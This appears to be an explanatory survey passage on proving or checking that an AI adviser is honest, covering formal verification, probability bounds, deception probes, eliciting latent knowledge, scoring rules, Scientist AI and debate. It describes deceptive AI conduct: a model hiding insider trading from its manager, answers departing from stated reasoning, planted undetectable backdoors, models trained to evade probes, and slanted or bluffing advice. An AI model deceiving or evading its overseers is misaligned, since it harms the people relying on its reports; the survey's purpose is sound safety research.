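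*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to check the system's outputs against the specification. For the pension adviser, the specification might be that no saver comes away with a false belief about fees. The world model would then have to predict something outside the program, namely what savers conclude from what they read.

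In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone will soon be able to build such models well enough to support strong guarantees. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail, but they had no proof that it would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

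Dickson thinks misinformation from chatbots may be even harder to model than dangerous DNA. A developer can't know who will read an answer or what they will do with it, so it isn't clear whose mind the model should represent. He adds that true statements and genuine photographs can mislead when presented out of context. The adviser that cites B's good three-year record misleads in this way.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, makes a similar objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He argues that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also considers the weights of even a small language model far too large for today's verification tools.

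*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* against the charge that its world models would be inaccurate. It explains that a world model can be imprecise as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This approach works well for the two pension funds. Nobody can predict what they will earn, but a model could specify only that both earn the same return before fees, between −5% and 12% a year. Fund A then finishes ahead in every case the model allows, because its fee is lower.

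It works less well for savers. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build such a cautious model of human psychology. A model that is never wrong about savers has to allow for those who skim, misremember or distrust the adviser. Some of them could draw a false conclusion from almost any accurate answer, so the verifier might reject nearly everything the adviser could usefully say.

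How much this matters depends on the specification. A proof that the ranking ignores the commission table doesn't need a model of savers or markets, and neither does a proof that a rule-based adviser says only what is on its list of beliefs. Dickson still expects code verification to remain worthwhile for powerful AI systems. His objection is strongest against guarantees that an adviser is truthful or never misleads anyone, which are closer to what savers want.

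Omohundro replied to Dickson with the example of bridges. Engineers can't predict everything that will happen to a bridge, but they have precise rules for building one, and bridges rarely fall. Someone could write those rules in the language of a proof tool such as Lean and prove that a new design follows them. They could do the same for AI advisers, with rules such as "compare the fees of all suitable funds" and "disclose every commission". But people trust the rules for bridges because many bridges have stood for a long time, and there is no comparable record of which rules keep an AI adviser honest.

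Omohundro also hoped that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce. Dickson agreed that AI would probably help with proving, but expected much less help with modelling and specification. Language models have since become good at writing proofs, so most of the remaining disagreement is about the other two.

Amer and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They accept exact guarantees for particular policies, but think a rule that bans outputs for their meaning or effect should state a tolerated error rate, the conditions of use and the kind of adversary it assumes. The pension operator could guarantee that every stated fee matches the fact sheet. It could also promise that the adviser will give misleading answers in at most one in a thousand conversations with ordinary savers, and report separately how it did when testers tried to make it mislead them.

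## What can be established from a trained model's weights?

If the pension operator hands over the model's weights as well as its code, an inspector can run the model on any question, record every number it computes, and change those numbers to see what happens. He still can't try all 10^5,000 possible questions, and nothing in the file is labelled as a belief. But he could try to prove something about the model's outputs without determining what it believes, or he could look for the beliefs themselves.

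### Proofs that cover a range of inputs

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a claim about the outputs, and tries to prove that the claim holds for every input in the set. It does this by passing ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers.

Suppose a tiny network decides which fund to rank first. Its only input is the saver's age, x, on a scale where 0 means 25 and 1 means 65. It has two hidden units,

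h₁ = max(0, 2x)

h₂ = max(0, 3x − 1)

and it ranks fund A first if the margin m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.6 is positive. The inspector wants to prove that it does so for every age from 25 to 65.

Over the whole range, h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 2, so m is at least 0 − 2 + 0.6 = −1.4. This bound is correct but too loose to show that m is always positive, because it combines the smallest h₁, which occurs at age 25, with the largest h₂, which occurs at 65. The verifier therefore splits the range at 45. Up to 45, h₁ is at least 0 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so m ≥ 0.1. Above 45, the bound is still negative (1 − 2 + 0.6 = −0.4), so the verifier splits again at 55. This gives m ≥ 1 − 1.25 + 0.6 = 0.35 from 45 to 55, and m ≥ 1.5 − 2 + 0.6 = 0.1 from 55 to 65. All three bounds are positive, so the network ranks A first at every age in the range.

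Practical verifiers get tighter bounds by using sloping lines as well as fixed ranges, and they can split on the state of a hidden unit as well as on the input. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 such tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the claim in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the problem sets.

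| Network | Parameters | Claim | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording does not change the class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice is right for a range of positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slight changes to the pixels do not change the class | 123 | 0 | 77 |
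| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | Violations of physical limits stay small | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | Slight changes to the pixels do not change the class | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has well over a thousand times as many parameters as the image transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every claim about it and left 77 claims about the transformers open. This is partly because the people who set the transformer problems had removed the easy ones. But transformers also contain more kinds of nonlinear operations than simpler networks, and these operations are harder for verifiers to bound. This makes a pension adviser harder to verify, because modern language models are transformers with billions of parameters.

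Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems. It may be right, but it gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition, and the rules don't yet require tools to output proofs that others can check. Ladner and colleagues name this requirement as a long-term goal. Checkable proofs matter a good deal to two rivals who share an adviser, because without them the rivals have to trust the verifier. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

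The sentence classifiers come closest to the pension case. One was trained on questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other on medical questions. A larger language model turns each sentence into a point in a 30-dimensional space, and a small network classifies the point. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box that contained all their points, and checked whether the small network classified every point in the box correctly. It did for 418 of 1,080 boxes.

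A pension operator could use a classifier like this to recognise questions about commissions and answer them with a fixed disclosure. A proof would then cover "Who gets paid if I buy B?" and every other wording that falls inside the box, but none outside it. A failed proof is hard to interpret because the counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the earlier step in which the larger model turns the sentence into numbers.

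### How likely is a bad answer?

A language model produces a reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, and the program running the model draws one of them, until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. A saver can therefore ask the same question twice and get a correct answer and then a false one. The inspector would like to know how often the false answer comes up.

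*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compute guaranteed limits on this probability for a given prompt. The method needs a check, called an "oracle", that marks a finished reply as pass or fail. It builds a tree of possible replies, called a token trie. Each branch is a token with its probability, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the probabilities along the path to it.

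The tips of the tree form the frontier. Each tip is a finished reply that passed the check, a finished reply that failed it, or unresolved. The lower bound on the chance of a passing reply is the total probability of the tips that passed. The upper bound adds the probability of the unresolved tips, because all of them might still pass. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved tip. If the reply is finished, BEAVER applies the check. Otherwise, it runs the model once to get the next tokens.

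Suppose a saver asks "Which fund charges less?" and the check fails any reply that names B.

| Step | What BEAVER does | Passed | Failed | Unresolved | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the model on the question: "A" 0.60, "B" 0.30, "Both" 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | Extends "A": the reply ends there (0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54) or continues (0.06) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | Checks the finished reply "A", which passes | 0.54 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.54 to 1 |
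| 4 | Extends "B": the reply ends there (0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24) or continues (0.06) | 0.54 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.54 to 1 |
| 5 | Checks the finished reply "B", which fails | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.54 to 0.76 |

If the inspector requires at least 90% of replies to pass, he can stop after these three runs of the model, because the pass rate can't exceed 76% however the unresolved replies turn out. If he wants tighter bounds, he can set a tolerance and let BEAVER continue until every unfinished text has a probability below it. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends the tree one step at a time reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model. A longer text is never more probable than its beginning, so any such method has to extend every unfinished text with a probability above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those.

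The researchers tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks: revealing email addresses from a leaked collection, completing code insecurely, and continuing a text offensively. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary requests with system prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counted as risky if fewer than 90% of replies would pass. On the offensive-text task, the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, was provably risky on 279 prompts and provably safe on one. The smallest, Qwen3-4B, was provably risky on 54 and provably safe on 142. Checking one prompt took about two minutes. A comparison method that drew random replies found far fewer risky prompts on this task with the same amount of computation. Each draw required one model run per token in the reply, and drawing the same reply twice added no information.

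These guarantees cover real language models with billions of parameters, far larger than the networks VNN-COMP's tools can handle. The pension inspector could use the same method with a check that every fee in the reply matches the fact sheet. He could also draw 300 questions at random from those that savers ask. If BEAVER certified the model as safe on all of them, he could be 95% confident that it is unsafe on at most about 1% of such questions. That would be a strong result for ordinary savers' questions, but it would do little to rule out an adviser that misbehaves only when a question contains some rare phrase.

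Reply length is a more immediate problem. The replies in the study had at most 16 or 32 tokens. Suppose the adviser writes 300 tokens, and the most likely next token always has a probability of 0.9. Then the most likely full reply has a probability of 0.9^300, or about 2 in 100 trillion. At a tolerance of 0.001, one of the values used in the study, BEAVER would stop searching every path after about 66 tokens, before reaching a finished reply. It could still count a reply as failed if the opening words broke a rule, but it could hardly ever certify that the adviser is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search grows explosively as replies get longer. Their guarantees also apply to only one way of drawing tokens, so an operator who changes that setting needs new guarantees.

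The check covers only the reply, so it can detect a wrong fee but not what the model believes. Using a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers may not solve this, because the answer can depart from the reasoning. In BEAVER, Wadhwa and colleagues tested two such models. When the reasoning contained a draft of the code that passed the security check, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. When the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse an offensive request, the answer rarely departed from it (in 5.8% and 3.0% of cases). An adviser could likewise settle on fund A in its reasoning and then have a high chance of recommending fund B, and an inspector who read only the reasoning would miss it.

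### Can understanding a network shorten the proof?

BEAVER uses only the probabilities a model outputs, not the way it computes them. An inspector who understood that computation might be able to rule out huge numbers of cases at once, as the induction proof did for the balances of the two funds.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a very small scale in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it follows. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, which differed only in their random starting points, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs. The researchers wanted to know how little computation they would need to prove an accuracy close to that.

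The obvious way to prove each model's accuracy is to run it on all 64^4 (nearly 17 million) possible lists of four numbers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. With ten numbers per list, there would be about 10^18 lists.

The researchers then looked inside the models and found a simple procedure. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much weight each item in its input gets. In these models, the weight grows about 3.4 times each time a number increases by one, so a number ten larger than another gets more than 200,000 times the weight. The models then output the number with the most weight.

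This allows a shorter proof. Take the list 12, 40, 7, 23. The model treats the last number differently because it makes its prediction from that position, and the other two smaller numbers, 12 and 7, are distractors. Attention computes a weighted average, so a mixture of two distractors can't interfere more than the worse of the two alone. The proof therefore checks lists made up of 40, 23 and only one of the distractors. If the model answers 40 on all of these, it must also answer 40 on the original list. There are at most 64^3, or about 262,000, such combinations, however long the lists are. The proof needs about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than running every list, and shows that the models are right on at least 95.3% of inputs, on average.

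Gross and colleagues then developed much shorter proofs that avoid even these triples by replacing parts of the network with simplified versions. They devised 102 proof strategies in all. The shorter proofs took around 2^21 operations, but the best of them guaranteed only about 70% accuracy, others around 30%, and a few almost nothing.

The trouble comes from the parts of the network that nobody can explain. One of the matrices that control attention consists almost entirely of a simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more weight, plus a small remainder that looks like noise. A proof that uses only the pattern must assume that the remainder has the worst possible effect. The matrix is also a product of several others. When the researchers simplified each of these separately, the worst-case error in the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof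 useless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

This problem could be severe in a large model. As a rough estimate, if each of 80 layers might magnify an error by 5%, a proof would have to allow for the error to grow by a factor of 1.05^80, or about 50. Most of the errors probably cancel in practice, but a proof can't rely on that without showing it. The models in the study had a single layer and lacked several standard components of language models.

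Picking the largest of four numbers is similar to picking the lowest of four fees, so the pension operator might be able to use such a proof for a small ranking transformer. But a guarantee of 95.3% is an average over all inputs. The remaining 4.7% could be spread at random, or could be exactly the cases in which fund B is on the list. An inspector worried about commissions should ask for a separate bound on the cases that include fund B.

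Proofs of this kind may be more useful for judging explanations than for certifying models. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that published contradictory explanations of the same network, though both looked valid. Auditors from rival camps could easily disagree in the same way about an AI pension adviser. If each camp turns its explanation into a proof, they can compare the guarantees. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of about the same length, the guarantee was better when the simplification was closer to what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore consider compact proofs a promising approach, although Jaburi is not neutral, having contributed part of a proof to the paper by Gross and colleagues.

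### The reporter that says what an expert would think

All these proofs compare outputs with a standard that somebody can write down. No such standard exists for much of what an adviser tells people, and they want to know whether it is withholding something.

Suppose fund B owns office buildings that rarely change hands, and a saver asks the AI adviser whether the buildings are worth the value listed in the fund's accounts. Experts who read the accounts find nothing wrong. The adviser has learned from thousands of other accounts that a pattern in these accounts usually comes before a large write-down, and its internal activity reflects this. Nobody will be able to check the buildings' value for years. How could the operator get the adviser to reveal what it has learned?

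Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, named this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). A natural approach is to train a second program, the reporter, which takes the adviser's internal activity and a question and outputs an answer. Experts supply the correct answers to 1,000 questions they can check, such as questions about funds that own only listed shares with daily prices. The operator adjusts the reporter until its answers match the experts' answers, then asks it about the office buildings.

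At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A translator finds the adviser's own estimate and states it in plain language, while a simulator works out what a human expert would conclude from the accounts and reports that. Both give the same reply when the experts can check the answer. When they can't, the translator reports that the buildings are overvalued, and the simulator reports that the accounts look fine. The training data contain only questions the experts can check, so they give no reason to prefer the translator.

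They may even favour the simulator. If the experts got 20 of the 1,000 answers wrong and the adviser had those 20 right, the translator would match 980 of the labels and the simulator all 1,000. Training would then push the reporter away from honesty because honest answers would be more accurate than the experts' labels.

A preference for simple reporters might not select the translator, even though the translator only has to read off an estimate that is already there. The adviser might represent information so differently from people that translating it is complicated. It may also already contain a good model of what experts think, because it was trained on their writing, and the simulator could reuse that model. Christiano and his co-authors considered this and several other training strategies, and found a possible failure case for each. They were looking for a method that works in the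 worst case, as a proof would require, and didn't claim that training would usually produce a simulator.

### Reading lies off a model's activity

A probe is the simplest kind of reporter. A language model's activity at a given layer is a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

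In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find such a probe without expert labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They looked for a pattern in the activity that behaves as a belief should. If it assigns "fund A is cheaper" a probability of 0.8, it should assign "fund A is not cheaper" a probability of 0.2. This is appealing because it doesn't depend on what the experts know. But the opinions of any consistent person have the same property. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that the problem with the simulator also occurs in a real model. When they added the opinion of an invented person called Alice to the text, the method could pick up what Alice thought instead of what was true.

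Later probes mostly learn from labelled examples of honest and dishonest answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained theirs on simple material, such as statements a model made after being told to be honest or to deceive. They then tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic situations, including one where the model had traded shares on inside information and concealed this from its manager. When they set the threshold to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

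Suppose an AI pension adviser gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are lies. A probe that catches 95% of lies and has a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 95 lies and 999 honest answers, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. The probe may be good enough for choosing which conversations a person should read, but it falls far short of certifying that a particular answer is honest.

These figures also depend on the kinds of lie that the researchers tested. To test detectors on varied lies, the benchmark *Liars' Bench* (2025) collected more than 70,000 honest and dishonest answers from four models. It sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. The adviser might lie about B's fee, for instance, or about its own reasons for recommending B. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that detectors often fail when they move from one type of lie to another, particularly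 when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) favours detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception. An operator could run several of these together, but each one adds false alarms, and none covers a kind of lie that nobody has thought of.

The most worrying failure is on lies that leave no trace in the transcript. If the adviser gets B's fee wrong, anyone with a fact sheet can catch it without looking at the weights. The inspector wants a probe for cases like the office buildings, where the text looks equally good whether or not the adviser is lying. So the useful measure is how much a probe adds to a careful reading of the conversation. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), Parrack and colleagues compared monitors that could see a probe's output with monitors that had only the text, and found an improvement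 that they called weak but encouraging.

A probe can also find information in the adviser's activity without showing that it influenced the advice. If the commission table is in the prompt, the activity will almost certainly contain the information that B pays a commission, because the model has processed the table. An inspector with access to the weights can remove this information from the activity and check whether the model still recommends B. A switch to A is good evidence of a slant. If the model still recommends B, the commission may nonetheless have influenced the advice, because the inspector may have removed only one of several copies of the information.

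### Who labels the lies?

To measure how often a detector is wrong, researchers need examples in which they know whether the model was lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that they don't have enough of these. A false statement isn't enough to show that the model lied, because it is often unclear what the model believes (see section 2). *Beyond Liars' Bench* also argues that older tests of truthfulness and flattery often don't distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that is deceiving. A probe that scores 95% on badly labelled examples might be detecting role-play, uncertainty, or an instruction to lie.

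One way to get better labels is to train a model to lie. Researchers call a model that they deliberately give a trait in order to study it a "model organism", and they check separately what it believes. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates lie detectors on such organisms and on models of different sizes. For the pension case, an auditor could have a copy of the adviser trained to sell B while still knowing that A is cheaper, then test whether the probe detects the lie. This seems well worth doing, since a probe that misses a lie the auditor planted is unlikely to catch others. A pass is harder to interpret, because a few hours of extra training may produce a crude kind of lying that is easy to see inside the model, while a preference for B that developed gradually over months of rewarded sales might look quite different. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes workarounds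 like this as valuable but not enough on their own.

The adviser may also use knowledge that it can't express. In July 2026, Gurnee and co-authors published work on verbalizable representations, which are internal states that a model can put into words. If the adviser's estimate that the office buildings are overvalued is one of these, a sufficiently honest model would state it when asked. If it isn't, the adviser could answer every question sincerely and the saver would still not hear about it. The adviser would nonetheless meet a specification that requires it to say only what it believes.

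All of this is harder when the operator doesn't want the inspector to succeed. An operator who knows which probe the inspector will use can keep training the model until the probe stops flagging it, without necessarily making the model more honest. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant some behaviours in a model that no one can find efficiently, even with all the weights. So if the inspector finds nothing but has reason to distrust the operator, he should ask to see how the model was trained.

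## Can a training method be proved to produce honest answers?

Suppose the operator also shows the inspector how it trained the adviser, including the data and the rule used to score its answers. The inspector still can't identify the adviser's beliefs in its weights, but he may be able to prove that the scoring rule never favours stating something other than what the adviser believes. When the answer is a probability and somebody later observes the outcome, the proof takes one line of algebra.

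### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the adviser has to state the probability r that fund A will be ahead of fund B in a year's time. Its penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − r)² if A is ahead and r² if it isn't. If the adviser believes that the probability is p, its expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report. The second is zero if r = p and positive otherwise, so only a report of p minimises the expected penalty. If an adviser believes the probability is 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.21 if it reports 0.7, and 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25 if it reports 0.9.

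Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Some natural rules lack it. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, the same adviser's expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 0.7 but only 0.30 for saying 1, so the adviser would do best to claim certainty. Developers pretrain language models with a different proper rule, in which the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

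Proper scoring rules also penalise a kind of dishonesty that calibration tests don't detect. The adviser in section 1 knew which seven of ten cheaper funds would do better, but gave all ten a 70% chance. It was perfectly calibrated, yet its average squared error would be 0.21. If it had said what it knew, its error would have been zero.

A network has no beliefs when training starts, so the theorem has to be interpreted a little differently for training. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. If the network contains information that would improve its forecasts, a version that uses this information in its answers gets a lower penalty than one that doesn't. A network that reaches the minimum penalty therefore uses all such information in its answers. This is probably the closest thing to a proof that training produces honesty, but it assumes that training reaches the minimum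 and that nothing else affects the score.

An extra reward of any size for higher forecasts breaks the second assumption. Suppose the adviser forecasts whether B will finish ahead, and the operator subtracts c × r from the penalty because optimistic forecasts sell more of B. The adviser now minimises (r − p)² − cr, so its best report is p + c/2, up to a maximum of 1. With c = 0.2, forecasts for B come out ten percentage points too high unless they reach that maximum.

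### Why a well-trained model makes things up

Proper scoring of text does not stop a model from producing false statements. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2023 that a calibrated language model must produce some, even if every sentence in its training text is true. Calibration here concerns how often the model produces different sentences, not any percentages in its output.

Their theorem is about arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as the date on which a fund manager took up his post. Suppose the training text mentions such dates 10,000 times, and 2,000 of these are the only mention of the fund concerned. A statistical estimate developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good then puts the chance that the next mention would be of a new fund at about 2,000/10,000, or 20%. A model that imitates the text will produce dates for funds that don't appear in it at roughly that rate, and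 it has to make up those dates. So about 20% of the dates it produces will be false, less some corrections for miscalibration and sample size.

In 2025, Kalai and three co-authors related a language model's rate of false output to its error rate on a seemingly easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can be used for this task by accepting the statements to which it assigns more than a certain probability. They proved that the rate of false output is at least about twice the error rate on a test in which half of the statements are false, again with correction terms. If a model misclassifies 5% of the statements, at least about 10% of its output will be false.

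Neither theorem makes falsehoods inevitable in a finished adviser, because later training can teach it to say "I don't know." Kalai and his co-authors argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They suggest telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points, so a guess made with confidence c earns c − 3(1 − c) = 4c − 3 points on average, which is positive only if c is above 0.75.

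An invented date isn't a lie in the sense of Sakama and colleagues, because the model doesn't believe the date is wrong in the way a liar does. It has spread its probability over hundreds of dates and stated one of them without qualification. Van Ditmarsch would call this bluffing, since the model makes the claim without believing it, and it fails the definition of honesty in section 1. A model can bluff without intending to mislead anyone and without earning a commission. The saver can't tell a bluff from a lie, though, and an adviser whose developers graded it this way will bluff most often on obscure funds, where she is least able to check.

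### Where the scoring proof lapses

The algebra assumes a known outcome to score the forecast against. Nobody will know for 20 years which fund served the saver better, and nobody may ever find out what the office buildings in fund B were worth on the day she asked. Developers therefore use human judgements as the outcome, and the scoring rule is still proper, but for forecasts of those judgements. Suppose the adviser puts the chance that the buildings are overvalued at 80%, but expects only 5% of experts to say so. Its average penalty is then 0.0475 if it reports 5% and 0.61 if it reports 80%. The best reporter that such training can produce is the one described in the previous section, which simulates experts.

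The algebra also treats p as fixed, and some forecasts change what they forecast. Suppose savers withdraw their money from fund B when the adviser predicts trouble there. If it publishes a probability r that B will suspend withdrawals this year, the real probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8r. Only r = 0.5 is still accurate after publication. But the expected penalty is now

0.1 + 0.6r(1 − r)

which is 0.25 at r = 0.5, the highest value it takes anywhere, and 0.1 at r = 0 and r = 1. An adviser trained on the results of its own published forecasts would therefore learn to say 0% or 100%. If it settles on 100%, it will cause the suspension that it predicts nine times out of ten, and its accuracy record will look good.

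### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators have proposed a system called Scientist AI that is meant to deal with both problems (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). It would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. It would pursue no goals, and people could use it for research or as a guardrail that vetoes dangerous actions by other AI systems. Bengio and his collaborators argued, without equations, that its training objective would have a single best solution and that more computing power would bring the system closer to it. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, the system could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world.

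*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions and theorems for one component, the Predictor. The Predictor counts as honest if only the prior, the class of models and the data determine its answers, with no influence from any preference about the effects of those answers. This definition does not require finding beliefs in the weights, and it allows an honest Predictor to be wrong.

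In this design, a program first converts every text into a record of one of two kinds. It records direct measurements, the results of computations, and proven statements as "X", and nearly everything else as "source S asserted X", with the date and place. For example, a brochure's claim that fund B is cheaper than fund A becomes "B's brochure stated in March that B is cheaper than A". That record is true if the brochure did state it, even if B is not cheaper. So the Predictor can learn from an unreliable brochure without taking its contents as fact.

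The saver wants to know whether X is true and cares little about what brochures state. So whenever a record has the form "S asserted X", a component called the Explainer must include "X is true" among the hidden variables that might explain the record. The Predictor assigns this variable a probability, which training adjusts to account for all the records together.

Bayes' rule shows how the probability that B is cheaper can differ from the probability that a brochure will say so. Suppose the Predictor starts with a 50% probability that B is cheaper. Brochures for B make this claim 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. One such brochure raises the probability to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. Then a regulatory filing states that B is more expensive, which filings do 95% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false. The probability that B is cheaper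 falls to about 7%, but the probability that another brochure will call B cheaper is still about 62%. A model that had only learned to continue brochures would give the saver something like the 62% figure when she wanted the 7% one.

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and the results of publishing its forecasts never feed back into the same training run, so it gets no reward for causing a run on fund B. It can still predict what publication would do. A program around it, the scaffold, looks for a forecast q that the Predictor would still give if it assumed q had been published. In the example, q is 0.5. Sometimes several forecasts pass this test, and the choice among them can affect what happens. Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to choose by explicit criteria that auditors can read.

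### Do the predictions converge?

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities one would reach by starting with a broad range of causal theories, giving simpler ones more weight, and updating on every record in the data. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that is zero at the posterior and positive everywhere else, but training can fail to reach that minimum. They assume, but do not prove, that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask it.

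They prove from this assumption that confident mistakes become rare. An answer is overconfident if the Predictor gives a claim more than 95% and the posterior gives it less than 90%. The two numbers then differ by more than five points, so if differences that large are confined to a shrinking share of questions, overconfidence is too. The proof is correct, and it is very short because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

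| Claim | What it assumes | Status in real training |
|---|---|---|
| The records are true | A converter labels every text correctly | The paper sets requirements but gives no finished algorithm |
| The posterior has the lowest penalty | The objective covers every question | An approximation, since training can sample only a tiny share of questions |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior | Training finds the minimum | Assumed; a large network can at best come close |
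| More data brings the posterior closer to the truth | Some theory in the range is correct, the data are informative, and causal laws stay the same | An idealisation |
| A question about X gets an answer about X | "X is true" explains the records better than people's habits of speech do, and keeps its meaning in new subjects | Untested |
| Training doesn't seek out harmful Predictors | Consequences earn no reward, and accidental favouring stays within a limit | Pretraining on fixed text meets the first condition and training on user approval breaks it; the second is untested |
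| Harmful Predictors are rare | Serious harm takes many coordinated errors | Untested |

The last two rows belong to the main safety theorem, which sorts all possible Predictors into bands by their training penalty. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training can raise that share. The probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a thousand. The theorem follows from adding up the bands, so the strength of the guarantee depends on C and R, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge cannot be computed directly in practice. Researchers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors in a band, but failing to find any would not show that it is small.

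They expect R to be tiny because a harmful plan needs many errors that fit together. They imagine a guardrail that must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000. They call this illustrative, and the theorem doesn't require independence. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A single false association between fund B and safety could bias the answers to all 100 users, and it would count as one mistake rather than thousands. In an appendix, they concede a related point, that the argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions to which the training penalty is barely sensitive.

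The ban on rewarding consequences may be the most useful part for the pension adviser. A reviewer can read the training code to see whether sales of B, or savers' satisfaction, ever enter the score, which is well within the reach of the code review described in section 3. But this check does not cover the operator's choice of data, and the theorem does not cover data that someone has selected to steer the result. An operator could give the Predictor true records of B's good years and leave out the bad ones.

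The 2026 paper reports no experiments. Its method doesn't start from an existing language model, because a model that has learned to imitate people would retain their habits. A full test would therefore require training from scratch on converted data. Bengio and colleagues suggest less demanding tests, such as asking about "X" and "S asserted X" in matched pairs, or checking whether a paraphrase changes the probability. They say they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the network may contain information that its hidden variables don't express in words.

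### Two advisers argue before a judge

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed in 2018, is a different way of training a model on questions that its overseers can't answer. Suppose one copy of the adviser claims that fund A will cost the saver less, and a second copy disputes this. The first breaks its claim into parts: A's annual fee is lower, A has no exit charge, and the saver will pay no tax on switching. The second disputes the part about the exit charge. The first cites the fund's terms, and the second points to a clause on page 14. The judge only has to read that page to pick a winner, which training then rewards.

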